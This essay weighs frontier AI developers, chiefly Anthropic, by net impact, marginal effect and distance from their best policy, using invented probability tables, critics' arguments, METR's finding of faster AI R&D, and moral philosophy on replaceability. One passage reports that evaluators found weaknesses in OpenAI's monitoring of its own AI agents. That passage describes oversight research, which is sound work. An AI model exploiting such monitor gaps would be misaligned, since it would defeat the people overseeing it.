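# Judging AI developers by their counterfactual impact or by the best action open to them

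## The three standards and a worked example

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Leaders of several such companies have warned that the technology could do catastrophic harm, but they continue to build it. Their usual defence is that the world is better off with them in the race than without them. Whether that defence works depends partly on facts about AI and partly on what we compare the company with, which people often choose without noticing. Net impact compares the actual world with one in which the company never existed. Marginal effect compares it with one in which the company made a single decision differently. The gap from the best compares it with the world the company would have brought about by doing the best it could. These three standards can give opposite verdicts on the same conduct.

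Two of these standards came into conflict in an exchange on the internet forum LessWrong in the summer of 2024. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, had reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used agreements that stopped former employees from disparaging the company and from disclosing that they had signed. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #72*, the Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish replied that the company was removing such terms and that its whole reason for existing was "to increase the chance that AI goes well".

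Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of AI models, had signed one of these agreements after spending six months at Anthropic. Once the company released him from it, he mostly praised Anthropic in *Neel Nanda's Shortform*. His biggest criticism was that the company seemed willing to push the frontier of capability and worsen the race between developers without clearly explaining why in public. A reader then asked whether Anthropic's policy work might spoil its net impact. Nanda answered that it was "totally plausible Anthropic has net negative impact", but that the same was true of almost any significant actor in a complex situation. He would still bet on Anthropic to push for more of the policies he favoured than any other lab.

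One commenter doubted the bet because a number of people in AI policy organisations had told them that Anthropic's policy work mostly did harm. Another objected that asking "is X net negative" tends to turn the discussion into whether X can justify itself as not net negative, and that people would do better to ask what the best actions open to X are. Someone can believe that a company does more good than harm and still be disappointed in how it uses its power and resources. The commenter did not know where the bar for a "responsible actor" should be, but put it "quite a bit higher" than barely net positive in expectation.

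Nanda and this commenter do not contradict each other. Nanda was estimating whether the company's total effect is positive or negative, and how the company ranks among its rivals. The commenter was talking about the gap between what the company does and what it could do. In much of the later argument about AI companies, people answer one of these claims with the other.

### Why a company builds what it fears

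Anthropic's argument is roughly that powerful AI is coming whether or not any particular company takes part, and that how well it goes depends in part on who is at the front when it arrives. On this view, a company that cares about safety will handle that position better than whoever would otherwise hold it, so it should be at the front, even though getting there means building the technology it worries about. Anthropic has called this "a calculated bet", in a passage that kouteiheika, a commenter on Hacker News, quoted to scoff at it.

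The bet succeeds if the good Anthropic does by being at the front outweighs the harm. In a 2023 submission to US regulators, Anthropic listed three ways it meant to make a difference from that position: safety research on large language models, corporate norms and voluntary standards that it would set and follow itself, and engagement with policy. The harms are the ones that worried Nanda, chiefly that one more strong competitor makes everyone else move faster.

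Much of the argument is about Anthropic because the bet is its reason for existing. Its founders left OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and started a competitor in 2021 with the stated aim of putting safety first. The same submission described its mission as a "materially positive impact on society", which its legal form as a public benefit corporation allows it to pursue even at some cost to shareholders. A company that describes itself this way invites people to check whether its overall impact is positive. It has also attracted many employees and supporters who care whether it is, and who would not have put the same effort into a company that promised only good products.

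The standards apply to OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot in the same way as to Anthropic, whether or not a company has ever claimed to make the world safer. In a LessWrong discussion titled *What makes an AI startup net positive for safety*, one participant held that every generalist frontier company has been net negative, while narrow AI companies with almost no chance of speeding up general-purpose AI are probably net positive. Unease inside the industry also extends beyond one firm. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, noted that 1,324 employees of frontier companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026.

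### Expected value, baselines and the three formulas

All three standards rest on expected value. To find the expected value of a policy, one lists the possible outcomes if the company follows it, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, and adds up the results. If there are only two outcomes, a good one worth 1 and a bad one worth 0, the expected value is the probability of the good outcome. A policy with a high expected value can still turn out badly.

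V stands for expected value. "Policy" means the company's whole course of conduct, including what it trains, releases, publishes and lobbies for, and how it treats its promises. Each of the three standards can then be written as a subtraction.

- **Net impact** = V(actual policy) − V(company never existed)
- **Marginal effect** of a decision = V(with the decision) − V(without it)
- **Gap from the best** = V(best achievable policy) − V(actual policy)

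Each standard compares the company's conduct with a baseline. For net impact, the baseline is what would have happened without the company. People can disagree about this even if they agree about everything the company has done.

The marginal effect of a decision is measured against a baseline in which the same company doesn't make that decision. The company's other decisions stay fixed, but other people's responses count as part of the effect. If a release prompts a rival to rush out its own model, the effect of the release includes the consequences of the rival's model. If the rival would have released a similar model a month later anyway, most of the effect may disappear. Holding the company's other decisions fixed is a little artificial, since the release may have funded the safety team. Removing the release but keeping the team assumes that the money would have come from elsewhere.

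The gap's baseline is the best policy in the option set, which contains the policies that count as open to the company. People disagree about what belongs in that set, and the size of the gap depends on it. The gap can never be negative, because the company's actual policy is one of its options and the best option is at least as good. Zero is a natural pass mark for net impact and for a single decision, but a gap of zero means that the company could not have done any better, which is true of hardly anyone. Anyone who judges by the gap therefore has to say how large a gap is acceptable, and the LessWrong commenter could not supply that number.

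Ranking companies differs from applying any of the three standards, because none of the three formulas includes a rival's score. Nanda's bet that Anthropic would do more for good policy than any other lab is a ranking of this kind. The safest company in a reckless industry may still have a negative net impact, a large gap, or both.

A broken promise is also different from a gap. In August 2026 Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* reported remarks by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on public distrust of the industry. Amodei wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". He was admitting that the companies had fallen short, which is closer in spirit to the gap than to net impact. But the admission measures them against what they promised. They may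 have promised more than anyone could achieve by now, in which case it overstates the gap, or less than they could do on safety, in which case it leaves out part of the gap.

People also disagree about what V should measure. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, argues in *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic's safety policy has focused too much from the start on possible future catastrophes and too little on the harm that present systems can do, such as ordinary chatbot errors. kouteiheika was concerned instead about military uses of AI and about the rich and powerful keeping the technology for themselves. Others give heavy weight to cures that faster AI progress might bring, so they see speeding up the field as partly a benefit. Two people with the same forecast can therefore disagree about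 whether net impact is positive or negative. The formulas allow any V, provided that a person uses the same one on both sides of the minus sign.

### An invented company

The following figures are invented to show how the standards work. No one can measure such quantities for a real company with anything like this precision. Suppose the future is either good or bad, so that V is the chance of a good outcome, and a company decides to release a powerful model early. An observer with the evidence available on that day puts the chance of a good outcome at 72% given everything the company does. The same observer thinks the chance would have been 70% if the company had never existed, 73% if it had held back the early release and changed nothing else, and 80% under the best policy open to it.

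Net impact is 72 − 70, or +2 percentage points. The marginal effect of the release is 72 − 73, or −1. The gap is 80 − 72, or 8. The company can truthfully say that the world is better for its existence. Critics looking at the same conduct can just as truthfully say that the release was a mistake, or that the company is wasting most of the good it could do.

The observer could revise one estimate at a time. They might decide that the race would have been slower without this company, and raise the figure for the world without it from 70% to 74%. Or they might keep the 70% but decide that investors, rivals and the law leave the company less room to act than it seemed, so that its best achievable policy would reach only 75%.

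| | Company never existed | Actual policy | Without the release | Best achievable policy | Net impact | Marginal effect of release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 70% | 72% | 73% | 80% | +2 | −1 | 8 |
| Slower race without the company | 74% | 72% | 73% | 80% | −2 | −1 | 8 |
| Less room to act | 70% | 72% | 73% | 75% | +2 | −1 | 3 |

In the second row the net impact is negative, so the company counts as harmful instead of beneficial, although it has not done anything differently. The gap is still 8. In the third row the gap shrinks to 3, and the net impact is +2, as in the first row. The marginal effect of the release is the same in every row.

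Someone who says 70 and someone who says 74 disagree about a history that never happened, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle the question. They can still agree about what the company should do next, because the formula for the gap uses neither number. The dispute between 80 and 75 is about what the company is able to do, which is also difficult to determine, but some of it can be tested. All of these comparisons depend on the 72, because V(actual policy) appears in the formulas for both net impact and the gap, and is one side of the comparison for the release.

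Net impact and the gap sum to V(best achievable policy) − V(company never existed), the most the company could contribute compared with never having existed. With the original estimates, that is 10 points, of which the company delivers 2. These numbers illustrate the LessWrong commenter's position that one can think a company is net positive and still be disappointed in it.

### What follows from what

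The standards are separate, but they are not wholly independent of one another. Take the option of closing down. If closing belongs to the option set, then the best achievable policy is at least as good as closing, simply because it is the best. A company with no gap does as well as its best achievable policy, and so it does at least as well as it would by closing:

If the gap is 0, then V(actual policy) = V(best achievable policy) ≥ V(closing down now).

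A company can have no gap and still have a negative net impact, because closing now does not have the same value as never having existed. Closing would not undo the effects the company has already had. Rivals have sped up in response to it, and its methods have spread. Its researchers would also take jobs elsewhere, quite possibly with a less careful competitor. Suppose the chance of a good outcome would have been 74% had the company never existed, that it would be 69% if the company closed today, and that the best the company can do from here is 73%, which is what it does. Its gap is zero and its net impact is −1. Its founders may have reason to regret starting it, but its directors would lower the chance of a good outcome by 4 points if they closed it now.

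Conversely, a company might have done most of its good early, by publishing safety methods that everyone now uses, while most of its future effect would be to speed up the race. Suppose the figures are 70% if it had never existed, 72% if it continues and 75% if it closes. Its net impact is positive, but it should still close or do something at least as good. Whether a company should shut down therefore depends on the options it still has, not on whether its net impact is positive or negative.

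On the day of the founding, by contrast, the founders can still choose not to start the company, and the value of that option is exactly V(company never existed). Their best policy is therefore at least that good, and if they and the company follow it, net impact cannot be negative. If the company instead has a net impact of −2, the gap measured from the founding is at least 2, because the founders could have avoided the whole loss by not starting it.

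One bad, avoidable decision is also enough to show that a company fell short of its best. If a release makes the outcome 1 point worse, and the company could have held it back without changing anything else, then the gap is at least 1. But a company can fall far short of its best even when no single change would improve its policy.

To see how, suppose the invented company has held back the early release, and the chance of a good outcome is 73%. It is considering two further steps. If it only slows its own training, rivals overtake it, it loses its influence over the industry's habits, and the chance falls to 71%. If it campaigns for a law that would slow every developer but keeps training at full speed, legislators do not believe it is sincere, the campaign uses up goodwill the company needed for other things, and the chance falls to 72%. If it does both, legislators find the campaign credible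 and pass the law, rivals slow down too, and the chance rises to 80%.

Each step taken alone lowers the chance, one by 2 points and the other by 1. A company that reviewed its decisions one at a time would reject both and could honestly defend each rejection, yet it would remain 7 points below what it could achieve. This happens because the value of each step depends on whether the company also takes the other. If the effects of decisions added up, the two steps together would lower the chance to 70%, and a policy that no single change could improve would be the best one. Decisions about AI development often interact in this way because much of their value depends on how competitors and governments respond. Showing that each of a company's choices was reasonable, given all the others, is therefore a weak defence of its overall course.

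On a fourth view, certain acts are wrong whatever their effects, and exposing people to a serious risk of death without their consent might be one of them. This view conflicts with all three standards, under which an act can be faulted only for its effects on V. Someone who holds it can accept every figure in the table, including the 80%, and still say that the company may not follow its best achievable policy if that policy includes such an act.

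## Net impact: whether the world is better because the company exists

Measuring a company's net impact requires describing a world without it, but people who say that Anthropic has made things better or worse often don't describe one. Supposing that Anthropic never existed doesn't settle what its founders did in 2021 instead, where its employees and investors went, or who sold AI to the customers that now buy Claude.

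A verdict also needs a list of causal channels, which are the ways a company changes how AI turns out, and a weight for each. Publishing a safety method is one channel. Making a rival hurry is another, and its weight is the change in the chance of a good outcome for each month by which powerful AI arrives sooner. If the channels don't interact, the calculation is:

**Net impact** = sum over all channels of weight × (level with the company − level without it)

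The last term depends on which world one imagines without the company.

### Three worlds without Anthropic

If the founders had stayed at OpenAI, it would have had one fewer competitor, but it would also have kept the people who led the work on GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, and would probably have pulled further ahead. The founders could have kept arguing for caution from inside, but they left after a bitter dispute with OpenAI's executives, so it is doubtful that they would have won much.

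Or suppose they had left anyway and done safety research at a university or a nonprofit. OpenAI would have lost them without facing a new competitor. The race is probably slowest in this world, which makes it the hardest comparison for Anthropic.

A third possibility is that another venture-backed firm, less interested in safety, would have taken Anthropic's place. The race would then have gone about as fast as it did.

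The figures below are illustrative. Each is the chance of a good outcome in the actual world minus the chance in the alternative at the top of the column, in percentage points.

| Channel | Founders stay at OpenAI | Founders do safety research elsewhere | Another firm takes Anthropic's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | +2 | +1 | +3 |
| Practices rivals copy, support for laws | +2 | +2 | +2 |
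| Speed of the race | −2 | −4 | −1 |
| Trust between developers | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| **Net impact** | **+1** | **−2** | **+4** |

Someone who thinks speed is twice as dangerous would double the third row, making the totals −1, −6 and +3. The first column's total turns negative, but the last column's stays positive because a replacement would have moved almost as fast.

Someone unsure what the founders would have done can give each column a probability and take the weighted average. With equal probabilities, the original totals average +1. With 20% on staying at OpenAI, 70% on research elsewhere and 10% on a replacement, they average −0.8.

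Defenders of Anthropic often complain that critics don't compare it with any alternative. They think that, realistically, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would lead the field without Anthropic, and they ask whether that world would have had as much testing with the UK's AI Security Institute or as much money for safety research. The complaint is fair, because even if Anthropic sped up AI development, we can't tell whether its net impact is good or bad until we know what else would be missing without it. But defenders also need some reason to think that nobody else would have supplied the testing and funding.

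### Why safety researchers might need the frontier

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the need to do safety research on frontier models as a major reason for the company's existence. The company expected many of the most serious problems to appear only in systems near human level. It also argued that some safety methods work only on large models, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and that researchers need to see how methods change as models grow. It added that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only people working with them could produce convincing evidence of the danger.

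If this is right, founders who had gone to a university would have achieved much less. Raising the safety-research figure in the middle column from +1 to +4 changes the total from −2 to +1. The argument is weaker if some other developer would have let outsiders work on its models. Outsiders do get such access now. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to a report on a three-week exercise in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety group, found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have given outsiders this access without a competitor that advertised its safety work.

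Anthropic acknowledged that its researchers had to avoid speeding up dangerous technology, but wrote that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious people studying systems far behind the frontier. It generally didn't publish research that made models more capable. It had also trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, but used it for safety research and didn't release it until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

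Anthropic also divided the future into three kinds of scenario, and its net impact looks different in each. In the optimistic kind, existing safety methods are nearly good enough, and Anthropic thought its actions mattered much less. In the intermediate kind, safety is achievable but takes a great deal of work, and the company expected to contribute most by finding and spreading safe training methods. In the pessimistic kind, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, and Anthropic's job would be to prove this and warn people. A company that has sped up the race does the most damage in these pessimistic scenarios, unless people believe its warning and act on it.

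In *Anthropic*, a set of reading notes, software designer Andy Matuschak objected that the document didn't discuss incentives, although the founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate. He also found no account of how Anthropic's actions would affect other labs. Anthropic did warn that rapid progress might set off competitive races, but it didn't say how much its own entry would add to one. Most estimates treat that effect as the largest negative item.

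When early supporters judged Anthropic's net impact, they may have assumed that it would barely affect the speed of the AI race. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes one author's claim that Anthropic's leaders gave investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier.

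### What rivals copied

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safeguards to specified levels of capability. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish similar policies, and Meta published its own in February 2025. METR later analysed the policies of 12 companies. According to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* (2026), a summary of METR's work, the policies share elements such as capability thresholds, security for model weights and deployment safeguards.

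The order of events fits the claim that rivals copied Anthropic, which is unusually concrete evidence for a positive effect. But METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped to develop the idea, and the British government asked leading companies to set out such policies before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Without Anthropic, the government could still have asked, METR could still have advised, and OpenAI might have gone first. The dates don't show whether Anthropic only sped up adoption by a few months or whether companies would have ignored the government's request without it.

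The number of policies is also a poor measure of how much safer anyone became. Remmelt Ellen of AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers, thinks these policies did more harm than good, because they were minimal promises that a company could change at any time and Anthropic's lobbying for them in Washington and London helped to delay binding rules. If Ellen is right, the copying of Anthropic's policy counts against the company's net impact.

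Anthropic's record on legislation divides people in a similar way. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against critical harms. In 2024 Anthropic lobbied to remove the bill's pre-harm enforcement and its proposed new state agency. After amendments, Anthropic gave the bill lukewarm support, and Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed the bill. Ellen counts the episode as harm. Supporters of the bill saw the letter as among the most helpful things to happen to it, because a leading developer was saying the law was workable. Since the bill failed, its direct effect on net impact is probably small either way, and most of the remaining effect comes from how it changed the next negotiation.

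### Whether the founders sped up the race

Ellen's main charge, made in 2025, is that Anthropic's founders sped up AI development. Before founding Anthropic, Amodei had co-led the OpenAI team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3. In January 2020, he and several future cofounders published a paper on scaling laws, which showed that models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them with more data and computing power. In Ellen's account, this work drew competitors' attention to scaling and showed them how to do it.

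Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles. The usual defence is that someone else would soon have built one, but Ellen replies that nobody else was close. Even after GPT-3, Google's head of AI research could not persuade its executives to invest much more in language models, and they changed course only after ChatGPT. Ellen thinks no safety work since then has been important enough to make up for the acceleration.

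Even if all of this is correct, much of it doesn't count against Anthropic's net impact, because GPT-3 and the scaling-laws paper came before the company and would exist without it. They count toward the founders' net impact, which one would measure from about 2019 against a world where the founders had refused to scale GPT at all. Ellen is concerned with the founders, and their earlier work is relevant to judging whether to trust them with a company.

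The competition since 2021 does count, though its effect is harder to quantify. Ellen concedes that Anthropic's early public models were not major advances on the state of the art and that it had been less reckless than OpenAI in its releases, but adds that "'less reckless' is still reckless". Ellen also gives technical safety research almost no weight, so the calculation must come out negative unless the company slowed the race.

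Some people who worry about AI risk instead dispute how much weight speed deserves. They argue that if they all stayed out of frontier companies, the people building AI would care less about the danger. Progress would also slow, but perhaps by only a few months, which they think would not be worth handing the work to people with no concern for safety. On this view, the effect of Anthropic drawing capable engineers into frontier AI depends on where they would have gone otherwise. It counts against the company if they would have worked on something else, but may count in its favor if they would have joined a less careful developer.

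Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic who also funds AI safety work, answered Ellen's criticism of the investors. He said critics usually imply that AI would have advanced much more slowly without his money. He thinks they are wrong, because prominent founders had no trouble raising funds. In most of the alternative worlds he imagines, venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start, perhaps at a better valuation. He allowed that pointing to investors who shared its concerns may have helped the company recruit, though he was unsure. He had hesitated to invest because it could signal approval, but he doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined.

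Tallinn's defence works for his investment, but not for the company. If other investors would have replaced his money, Anthropic would exist without him, so he made little difference even if Anthropic's net impact is large and negative. He accepted that the criticism was fair under functional decision theory, which says to choose as if deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. If every investor with his concerns had declined, the company might have had different backers and perhaps different priorities. His policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on safety, so his giving grows with his wealth, and he thinks it is most needed if AI progresses quickly. His giving adds a benefit, but one that depends on the industry's success.

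Later money is harder to dismiss as replaceable because there is so much of it. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. The combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and, at the time of writing, at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026. Revenue pays for computing power, which is used to make better models, which bring in more revenue. But part of the rise in the growth rate comes from Anthropic, the faster-growing company, making up more of the total, which moves overall growth towards tenfold. Some of Anthropic's customers would also have bought from OpenAI instead, so not all of Anthropic's revenue counts as extra investment in AI.

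### How fast Anthropic is going

The best recent evidence on acceleration comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reported that, in the main measurement, the models improved 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

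Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also stressed that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the results may not apply to more complicated work. Using only publicly available models would have given a slower estimated pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the estimate at about 1.7 times before recent internal models were added.

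METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculated how much faster the researchers themselves would have to be in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capability grows through more computing power and better algorithms, so their growth rates add. If compute keeps its old pace, doubling total growth means tripling the contribution from algorithms if they supplied half of the earlier growth, or multiplying it by 2.5 if they supplied two thirds.

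Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter about equally and that only labour had increased, so effective labour would have to grow by roughly the square of the increase in algorithmic progress. Progress 2 to 3 times faster would therefore require 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra settled on about 10 times, with much uncertainty. Anthropic's staff had informally reported about 12 times.

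Net impact depends partly on whether safety researchers get the same help. Ten times as much labour could improve methods for controlling models as well as methods for building them. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. We therefore lack the one measurement that might have let us compare a positive effect with a negative one.

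METR compared Anthropic with its own past, and its assessment has no figures for a world without the company. Anthropic existed and competed even in the slower period from March 2024 to October 2025. If AI tools are now speeding up every developer, OpenAI and Google could have had the same acceleration without Anthropic, perhaps employing some of its researchers. The difference between the 1.9 for Anthropic and the 1.4 for all developers does not measure Anthropic's contribution either. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others, and either would produce a difference even if Anthropic had not affected the race.

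The redactions are a small piece of evidence about spillovers. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". So the company believes its methods would help rivals if those methods leaked, and it tries to prevent that, but it can't keep rivals from reacting to the models it sells.

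Faster progress also doesn't imply present danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, although it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Faster progress matters mostly because of later models and how little time people will have to prepare for them.

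### The belief that one must lead

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and left in late summer 2026. One reason for leaving was no longer being confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes the founding premise as sincere and the employees as largely altruistic. But people who think their company will do more good than its rivals have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromises on safety that serve that end.

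Zarkesh traces the change through Anthropic's strategy. At first the company was unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Then it meant to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and by the end it considered pushing towards self-improving AI desirable. It also withdrew a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. In the letter, Zarkesh credits Anthropic with setting precedents on safety and transparency, publishing research, and making recent sacrifices such as delaying a large training run. Zarkesh weighs these against the pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI, and the help Chinese developers got through distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Zarkesh worries more that Anthropic's distrust of competitors and of China has made cooperation harder.

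This last channel affects the estimate itself, because Anthropic's net impact in the third column of the table depends on how bad the replacement would have been. The less its staff trust OpenAI, the better their company looks. Zarkesh thinks this gives them an incentive to stay pessimistic, since a kinder view of competitors makes Anthropic's acceleration harder to defend. The letter cites OpenAI's decision to publish measurements of how well its models predict text, which are normally kept secret, as a real step towards a shared way of slowing down. Zarkesh adds that OpenAI may also expect to benefit from a system based on that measure.

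Zarkesh's testimony about motives should be taken seriously, because Zarkesh spent nearly two years inside the company and admits to having missed the extent of this bias until after leaving. It is weaker evidence about what the world would be like without Anthropic. If OpenAI has become more careful, Anthropic may be part of the reason, through its research, its policies or the employees it could attract away. A critic who uses today's more cautious rivals as the baseline for a 2026 without Anthropic is therefore including an improvement that Anthropic may have helped to cause. Defenders make the opposite mistake when they imagine the rivals as they were in 2021 and assume that nothing else could have changed them.

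### Whether any baseline is the right one

Even if everyone knew exactly what the founders would otherwise have done, they might still disagree about whether the company's net impact is positive or negative. In *Good and bad actions*, Norcross (1997) examined consequentialism, the view that only consequences matter in judging acts. He concluded that a consequentialist can judge an act only as better or worse than possible alternatives, and that no further fact makes it simply good or bad.

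In one of Norcross's cases, ten people's lives depend on a row of buttons numbered from 0 to 9. If the agent pushes nothing, all ten die. Pushing a button causes as many deaths as its number. The agent pushes 9, which saves one person, but could have saved all ten by pushing 0, without any sacrifice. Pushing 9 was better than doing nothing and much worse than pushing 0, and Norcross thinks a consequentialist has nothing to add about whether it was a good act.

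Comparing an act with what would have happened otherwise can hide the harm it does. Imagine that an angry man who usually beats people badly holds back on one occasion and only bruises someone. If he had not struck that blow, he would have struck a harder one. His victim is better off than he would otherwise have been, yet it would be strange to deny that the man harmed him. The same problem can arise in the first column of the table. Suppose the founders would otherwise have stayed at OpenAI and made it much faster and no safer. The worse they would have behaved there, the better Anthropic's net impact becomes, and the company gets credit for averting harm that its founders could also have avoided by neither staying at OpenAI nor starting Anthropic.

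Norcross's argument implies that none of the columns gives the company's real net impact, but it doesn't make the figures arbitrary. Once someone names an alternative, there is a fact about whether Anthropic's existence is better or worse than that alternative, even if nobody can discover it. Net impact is defined by comparison with the company's absence, but all three columns describe ways it could be absent. A probability-weighted average of them gives the outcome to expect if the company had not existed. It can't show that this is the comparison people ought to care about.

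A principled baseline might be what anyone could reasonably expect of a minimally decent agent. In the button case that means pushing 0, so pushing 9 was bad. The test is harder to apply to Anthropic, because people disagree about what decent founders with those fears would have done in 2021. Someone who thinks they should have stayed away from frontier development will choose the middle column, so their apparent measurement of net impact will include a moral judgement.

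A more practical reply to Norcross is that the company's absence is the natural baseline for someone deciding whether to found, fund or join it. This is largely right for the founders, who could have chosen not to start the company in 2021. But they would still have had to choose between staying at OpenAI and doing research elsewhere. Founding the company therefore had to be better than the best of those alternatives, not just the one they would have taken by default.

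The reply is less useful to a funder. Tallinn was choosing between funding Anthropic himself and, by his own account, letting someone else fund much the same company. Someone who joins in 2026 is choosing whether to add one person to a company that will carry on either way. Saying no would not bring about a world without Anthropic in either case, so the company's net impact since 2021 can be negative while a particular investment or job does good, or the reverse. Each decision needs its own comparison, which is closer to Norcross's view than to the reply. The company's whole record is still useful to a funder or recruit as evidence of how its leaders behave under pressure, and to anyone thinking of leaving a frontier developer to start a safer one.

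## The effect of a single decision and the argument that someone else would do it

People who do dangerous work often think that the marginal effect of their own decision is close to zero, because someone else would do the work if they refused. The replaceability argument turns that thought into a moral defence:

1. If I refuse, someone else will do it.
2. The outcome will then be no better than if I had done it.
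3. An act that makes the outcome no worse is not wrong.
4. So it is not wrong for me to do it.

Bernard Williams gave the standard example in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health and small children, and he can't find work. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist answers that the research will continue without him, and the job would go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and would pursue the work with more zeal.

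The argument that someone else would do it requires only that refusing make no difference, but George's refusal would make the outcome worse. Anthropic similarly argues that if it were not at the frontier, a less careful developer would take its place, as the zealous chemist would take George's.

### How likely the replacement has to be

The first premise is a forecast, and "someone else will probably do it" is not enough. Suppose the chance of a good future is 80% if nobody builds a certain system, 72% if a careful company builds it, and 70% if a less careful company does. If the careful company refuses, the other one builds the system with probability p. Then, in percentage points:

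**Marginal effect of building** = 72 − [70p + 80(1 − p)] = 10p − 8

The careful company raises the chance of a good future by building only if p is above 80%. At 60%, which most people would call likely, building lowers that chance by 2 points. If the rival would be just as careful, so that 72 replaces 70, the effect is 8p − 8, which is negative unless p is exactly 100%. So a company that is no better than its rivals can say that building makes the outcome no worse only if it is certain that a rival would build anyway.

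A forecast that someone else would build the system should also include when they would build it. If a rival would build it two years later, a refusal gives researchers two more years to improve safety methods and governments two more years to pass laws. This is why Ellen's claim that nobody else was close to a product like ChatGPT matters so much. Tallinn's claim that venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic anyway is easier to believe, because one investor's money can replace another's. People with rare expertise are harder to replace, but they are most often told that their refusal would change nothing.

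### Whether the outcome would be the same

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, rejects the second premise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he recalls wondering whether to work in AI at all, and deciding that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI. He writes that where many actors can build powerful AI, how they do so matters enormously, because developers decide which safeguards to install and whether to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

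If the builder's conduct changes the risk a great deal, that supports a careful company's decision to take part, but it also makes the company fully responsible for how it takes part. The company can't excuse a rushed test or a weak safeguard by pointing out that someone else would have built the model. The rival's existence may justify building the model, but the rushed test should be compared with the same company building the same model and testing it properly.

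### Whether an act that changes nothing can be wrong

Jonathan Glover examined the third premise in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He separated the claim that an act makes no difference from the claim that the difference is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat, each with a hundred beans. In the first raid, each bandit steals one villager's whole lunch. In the second, each bandit still steals a hundred beans, but takes one from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has made a noticeable difference to anyone. Glover answered that where harm comes in degrees, each person causes a fraction of it, even if nobody could detect that fraction alone.

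That answers people who each add a little to a large harm, but it doesn't help with George. If another bandit is waiting to replace anyone who stays at home, staying at home saves no beans. Glover was sympathetic to judging acts by their consequences, so he couldn't simply call the replaceable bandit's act wrong. He stressed that people overlook the side effects of refusing, such as encouraging others who have doubts.

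Side effects can't be the whole answer. Suppose a hired killer knows that a second killer will shoot if the first does not. The victim would die either way, and nobody would hear of a refusal, but most people would still say that the first killer must not shoot. If they are right, the third premise is false for at least some acts, and the question is whether building a dangerous technology is one of them.

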